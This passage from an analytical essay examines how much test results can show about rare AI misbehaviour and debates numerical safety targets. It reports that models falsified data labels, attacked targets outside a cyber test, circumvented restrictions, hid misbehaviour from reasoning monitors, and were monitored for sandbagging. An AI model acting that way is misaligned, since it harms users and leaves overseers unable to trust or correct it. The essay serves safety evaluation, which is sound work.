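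Barrett and colleagues list "No derivation of the numeric target and no confidence assessment" among the open objections to their own top claim. Most of the evidence for the new code checks is still "to be gathered". They consider the case too immature for a confidence assessment, and they changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on it. The figure is therefore a target for a future argument, and it would be wrong to cite it as evidence that any coding agent is that safe.

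The target also looks less strict when many companies use it. If a thousand companies each just met it, renewed it every quarter and had independent risks of failure, the chance of unacceptable harm at at least one of them within a year would be 33%.

### Rates and zeros from 2026

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has unusually good data for this kind of calculation. OpenAI had Astra write a new final turn for each of 54,218 past coding tasks by its own employees, with another model simulating the tools. An automated monitor rated misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 includes deleting cloud data without asking, and severity 4 means the behaviour was part of a broader misaligned plan.

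Apollo Research, a safety testing organisation, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. In some runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause.

| Result for GPT-6 Astra | Count | Upper bound on the rate, 95% confidence | Events that the bound allows in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 4 | 0 of 54,218 | One in 18,100 | 55,000 |
| Severity 3 or above | 34 of 54,218 | One in 1,200 | 835,000 |
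| False labels, harm explained | 0 of 20,000 | One in 6,700 | 150,000 |
| False labels, harm not explained | 17 of 10,000 | One in 390 | 2.6 million |

The bounds treat the tests as independent and the judges as accurate. With a 5% risk budget, the clean result for severity 4 would support a claim of no such events in about 930 tasks. If each of the 35 million weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work asked for one turn of work a week, the same bound would allow about 1,900 severity-4 events a week. The true number could be zero, but this test can't show that. OpenAI describes the simulation as a better guide to internal use than external use.

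Apollo's two results show how much a count of zero depends on the test conditions. At the rate seen without the explanation, about 34 of 20,000 runs would have had false labels. All 20,000 clean runs also came from one simulated task, so they provide little evidence about other tasks. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way, because it had only a few days and Astra often showed that it suspected a test.

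The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Astra's behavior depended on its instructions when it simulated difficult cybersecurity tests. Astra attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

OpenAI mainly uses the coding simulation to compare models, and it is much better suited to that. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 flags at severity 3 or above on the same tasks, and Astra received 34, a reduction of 53%. But getting from Astra's rate to one in 19.5 billion would take about 21 more reductions of that size.

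Even the comparison depends on the monitor, which judged the models by their written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than Sol's. If the monitor caught less than half the share of Astra's misbehaviour that it caught of Sol's, that alone could explain the drop in flags. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* calls a model that misbehaves less often but hides it better "exactly the scary combination". Transformer, a news site, called it irresponsible to market Astra as the world's most aligned model on such questionable evidence. On the narrower point about monitoring, OpenAI replies that many highly destructive actions would be obvious without the reasoning.

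The card also reports that Astra never tried to get around a second model that had blocked its action, and never attacked the decoy systems planted in a hacking test. The text does not include the number of runs behind either result, so neither can be used to calculate a bound on the failure rate. OpenAI warns that the decoy result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

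Readers can sometimes work out a minimum for the number of runs when it isn't reported. In OpenAI's workplace tests, with a policy telling the model when to ask for approval, Astra circumvented restrictions in 0.0% of runs and Sol in 0.2%. If 0.2% is a rounded share of runs, Sol had more than 400 runs, because one failure in 400 or fewer would round to a higher figure. If Astra had as many runs and no failures, its failure rate here is below 0.75%. OpenAI made the tests deliberately difficult, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower, but a bound of 0.75% is far too loose to support a claim that every interaction is safe.

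Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its internal monitoring of Claude Opus 5 had caught attempts to get around safeguards or gain illegitimate access in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At that rate, a billion completions could contain up to 100,000 attempts. Anthropic also found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but its summary doesn't give the number of completions monitored, so readers can't tell how rare sandbagging must be. The monitoring caught at least two attempts of the other kinds, so it must have covered more than 20,000 completions. If the monitor would have recognised sandbagging, finding none in 20,000 completions puts the rate below one in 6,700, while finding none in a billion would put it below one in 330 million.

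### The dispute over numerical targets

Supporters of numerical targets can argue that these calculations show when a result is less reassuring than it sounds. For example, "no severe misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks" covers only about 930 future tasks. Rabanser and colleagues note that every safety-critical industry sets target probabilities for catastrophic failures, and they treat any decline in an agent's safety as a breach of a hard limit. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) expresses the hope that quantitative bounds could one day provide assurance like that for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but states that the methods of the time could not do this for the most advanced models.

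Much of the field still has more basic problems than false precision. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveyed 210 benchmarks and found that they typically report a single estimate without a confidence interval. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

A number can make a weak argument look rigorous. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score, 0.18, is below a threshold of 0.25. If that score came from 18 failures in 100 tests, the organisation could not rule out a true failure rate of 25% at 95% confidence, because a system with that rate would fail 18 times or fewer about 6% of the time. The paper also warns that statistical arguments are sensitive to assumptions of independence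 and unchanging conditions.

Daniels and Tudor go further and reject most failure rates for software. They describe a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run. After 65,535 correct runs, the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in 21,800, but the next run is certain to fail. Another program works for 35,040 hours before mishandling 29 February. They also object to treating a million copies running for an hour each as equivalent to one copy running for a million hours. An AI developer makes the same mistake by using short test conversations to support a claim about agents that run for weeks. Under DO-178C, the American aviation software standard, engineers likewise can't assign software a failure rate on the grounds that they followed a demanding process.

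These examples are good reasons to distrust a forecast based on testing alone, but they do not show that a risk budget is meaningless. The company that runs the program with the counter can still require that the chance of failure in the next year be at most 5%. It would then need an argument that covers counters and calendars, which no number of clean runs would provide. Daniels and Tudor want evidence of safety before software enters service, which is compatible with a numerical target.

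Numbers also lose their meaning when people copy them without their units. Rabanser and colleagues write that SIL 4, the strictest level in an international standard for electronic safety systems, requires a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁵. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the standard's table, which sets the SIL 4 range at 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ *per demand* for systems that rarely have to act, and 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ *per hour* for systems in constant use.

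A regulator can reasonably require both the number and the calculation behind it, and reject a claim that lacks either. The number should also be no more precise than its weakest input. In the better claim above, lowering the assessor's belief from 90% to 80% while keeping the 330 million clean runs would raise the worst-case risk from about 5% to about 10%, so reporting the risk as "4.93%" would overstate the precision of the evidence.
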